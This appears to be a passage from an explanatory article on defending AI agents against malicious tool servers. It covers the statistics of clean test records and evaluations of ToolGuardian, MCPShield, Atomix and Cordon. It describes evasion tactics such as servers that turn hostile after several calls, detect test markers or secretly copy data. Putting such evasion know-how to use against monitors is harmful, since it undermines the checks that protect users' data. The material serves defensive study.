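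The total of 14 correct results counts restricted tools as admitted. At that level of evidence, the policy restricted all eight harmless tools and the two malicious tools it failed to reject, so restricting a tool did not show whether it was malicious. With only 16 tools, one different decision would change the accuracy by about six percentage points.

ToolGuardian can also check calls during a task. In one scenario, a database tool and a GitHub tool are each harmless, but the policy stops the agent from sending database records to GitHub. The system classified all 20 scenarios correctly, although Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. A simpler version of the policy wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios when they removed its rules about combinations.

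### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester makes *n* calls and sees nothing wrong. Let *r* be the share of calls on which the tool misbehaves. If the calls are independent, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − r)^n = 0.05
r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean calls, the bound is 1%. If the tool misbehaved on more than 1% of calls, the chance of 300 clean test calls in a row would be less than 5%.

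A tester would need about 3,000 clean calls to lower the bound to about 0.1%, the earlier break-even point for a loss 1,000 times the benefit. For a loss only 50 times the benefit, about 150 clean calls are enough.

These figures hold only if the tester notices every bad call. If the test detects only a share *d* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). With *d* at 10%, 300 clean calls show only that the tool misbehaves on less than 10% of calls. If a remote server secretly copies messages and the tester can see only its replies, *d* is zero, and no number of clean calls can put a limit on how often the copying happens.

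Making many calls also helps only if the tool misbehaves some of the time. One properly observed call is enough to expose a tool that copies every email. But the result applies only to the version tested. Thousands of clean calls to version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would have given no evidence about the line its developer added in 1.0.16.

### Servers that wait

The 3/*n* rule holds only if the calls are independent and the tests resemble real use. The Deadbugz server, which Fogel analysed, violated both conditions because it turned hostile only after a client's third call.

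If 100 testers had each connected to this server, made three calls and left, they would have had 300 clean calls between them and an upper bound of 1%. Yet every client that made a fourth call and then fetched the tool definitions again would have received the hostile version. A single tester who made 300 calls in a row could also have missed it by checking only the results of calls, because the changes were in the server's definitions and prompts, which the tester would have had to fetch again.

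A longer test would catch a three-call delay if the tester kept refetching the definitions. But an attacker can just as easily wait for 1,000 calls, a certain date or a particular customer.

*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against servers like this. The system makes dummy calls before the agent uses a server, then runs the real calls in a guarded environment that blocks and records forbidden actions. Every few calls, it compares the server's recent behaviour with how it behaved earlier. The researchers tried it on 16 malicious servers that changed their behaviour between the fifth and fifteenth call, with six language models making the judgments.

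| Stage | Share of the waiting servers caught, average of six models |
|---|---|
| Dummy calls before use | 25% |
| Guarded environment during use | 47% |
| Comparison with earlier behaviour | 18% |
| Total | 90% |

Dummy calls caught 2% to 55% of waiting servers, depending on the model, and some of those catches may have been luck. With Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, dummy calls flagged waiting servers no more often than the system wrongly flagged harmless ones. False alarms ranged from 2% of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini to 29% with Qwen3-235B.

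MCPShield's dummy calls also carry a marker that identifies them as tests. An attacker who knew this could make the server behave well whenever the marker was present. Removing the marker would help, but a server might still detect a test from its invented names or new accounts.

Watching real use avoids this problem, because there is no test to recognise. But the first bad call involves real data, so the guard has to stop the effect before it happens. MCPShield can do this only because it runs the server itself. MCPShield assumes that users host the servers locally.

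### Which effects can be held back or undone

The benefit of holding an effect back depends on what would happen if the monitor let it through and later found a problem.

| Effect | Can the host hold it back? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Local file write | Yes, by using a temporary copy | Yes, if the original is saved |
| Database change | Yes, if the database lets the host delay the final save | Often, though other people may already have used the new data |
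| Payment | Yes, until the host submits it | Sometimes, by a refund and perhaps with a fee |
| Sent email | Yes, if a trusted program does the sending | No |
| Data sent to a remote tool | Yes, but the tool can't start work until it arrives | No |

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to decide when each effect should happen. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

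In a test, Atomix released none of the 500 emails that should not have gone out and delivered all 500 that should have. A system that relied on undoing mistakes afterwards let out 400 of the bad emails. By the 3/*n* rule, no failures in 500 attempts gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The researchers report 0.74% because they used a two-sided interval, which is more cautious.

In a test that deliberately gave the email action the wrong effect class, Atomix released 300 of the 500 bad emails. Holding effects back therefore depends on correct effect classes. In Atomix, the developer who connects the tool assigns the class, rather than the tool's author.

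An agent can keep working while an email is held, but it can't use a search result it hasn't received. Releasing several held effects is also risky, because the second may fail after the first has gone out. Zhou and Zhang describe a related problem with payments. If a connection times out, the agent may not know whether the payment went through. A payment service can recognise a repeated request by its identifier. But an agent that changes its plan may alter the amount or switch to another tool, and the second attempt then looks like a new payment.

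### Cordon

Cordon, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, holds back the effects of a whole task and checks them together. It treats the task as a transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that all take effect or all fail. Cordon handles each task in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** File changes go into a temporary copy, which the agent can read as though they were real. Emails and other outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon records which earlier results each new step used.
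2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the combined record of data, changes, messages and permissions.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the checks pass, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards both.

Before commit, Cordon checks the path that data took as well as the final action. It looks for secret data going to an unauthorised destination, even if the agent has summarised or encoded it. It also checks whether untrusted text has led to a change in a sensitive file, and whether each human approval covers the exact action and recipient.

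For example, an agent investigating a system failure may read a log that contains a secret key, write a summary and prepare to post it on Slack. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may reveal the key in a form that a filter won't recognise. Cordon can stop the post because it recorded that the summary came from the log.

Cordon's design responds to the limit described earlier, that a monitor can't reliably tell a permitted history from a forbidden one if both look the same to it. A monitor that checks only the Slack message may receive the same input whether the text came from a secret log or a public page. Cordon can tell these cases apart because it also has a record of the earlier steps. But the limit still applies to Cordon when a remote tool secretly copies the input it receives.

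Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Defences modelled on existing methods stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one task, an ordinary-looking helper command secretly changed the computer's SSH settings. Cordon found the change in the temporary copy and discarded it.

The comparison favours Cordon, because the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk it checks for and used their own simplified versions of the other defences. Its effect on speed depended on how the person reviewing risky actions responded:

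| Setting | Average time per task | Tokens used, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Without Cordon | 25.6 seconds | 1.89 million |
| With Cordon, risky actions approved | 31.4 seconds | 1.36 million |
| With Cordon, risky actions rejected | 23.6 seconds | 1.42 million |

Approvals made tasks about 23% slower, while rejections saved time by ending tasks early. Excluding time spent waiting for approval, tasks ran about 25–28% faster with Cordon than without it, partly because the agent made fewer calls to the language model. These times come only from risky tasks, so they are a poor guide to ordinary work. On two sets of harmless tasks, the agent completed about as many with Cordon as without it (90% with and 87.5% without on one set, and 100% in both cases on the other). Undoing a failed step took about 4 milliseconds, but commands take longer to run in large projects because Cordon first copies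 the project's files.

Cordon would probably have missed the Postmark theft, even though the package ran on the user's machine, because it checks the call before the package adds the second recipient. An adapter placed between the agent and the package has the same problem. Cordon is better suited to the Deadbugz and invoice cases, where the agent would have had to send private data to an outsider. It could have stopped that if the agent's file reads and tool calls went through it and the policy barred those recipients.

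### Remote services

A host can hold a call to a remote tool, check the text it would send and cancel the call, but nobody can recall the text once it has gone out. The user can close the account or ask the operator to delete the text, but cannot confirm that no copies remain.

A trial run doesn't solve this, because the operator's part of the work happens outside the sandbox. Testing from outside can still find flaws that show up in replies. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 live servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received entries in GitHub's register of security flaws. A tester can also send a remote service a unique dummy password and watch for attempts to use it. This may expose a thief who acts on stolen data, but not one who only stores it.

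If Cordon can't observe a tool's effects, it either refuses the call or records that the task has crossed a boundary. The record helps a later investigation but doesn't prevent a disclosure.

### Whether the delay is worthwhile

A check before release is worth its cost only if it catches enough of the harmful calls. Using the earlier starting figures, a harmless email is worth 1, a harmful one loses 1,000, and 0.5% are harmful. Let *d* be the share of harmful calls that the check catches and *c* the cost of the delay. If the check never stops a harmless email, the expected value of allowing emails that pass is:

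```
0.995  −  5 × (1 − d)  −  c
```

Even if the delay does no harm, allowing the email is better than blocking it only if the check catches at least about 80% of harmful calls. If the delay lowers the value by 0.1, allowing the email with a check that catches 95% of harmful calls has a value of about 0.65. If false alarms also stopped 29% of harmless emails, the value would fall to about 0.36.

For a local email tool, a check on the outgoing message could catch nearly every hidden recipient, so a short delay is easy to justify. For a remote tool that copies messages on its operator's machine, *d* is zero. Holding the call might still catch a mistake by the agent, such as the wrong recipient, but it would not stop the copying. At these stakes, the monitor should still block the email.
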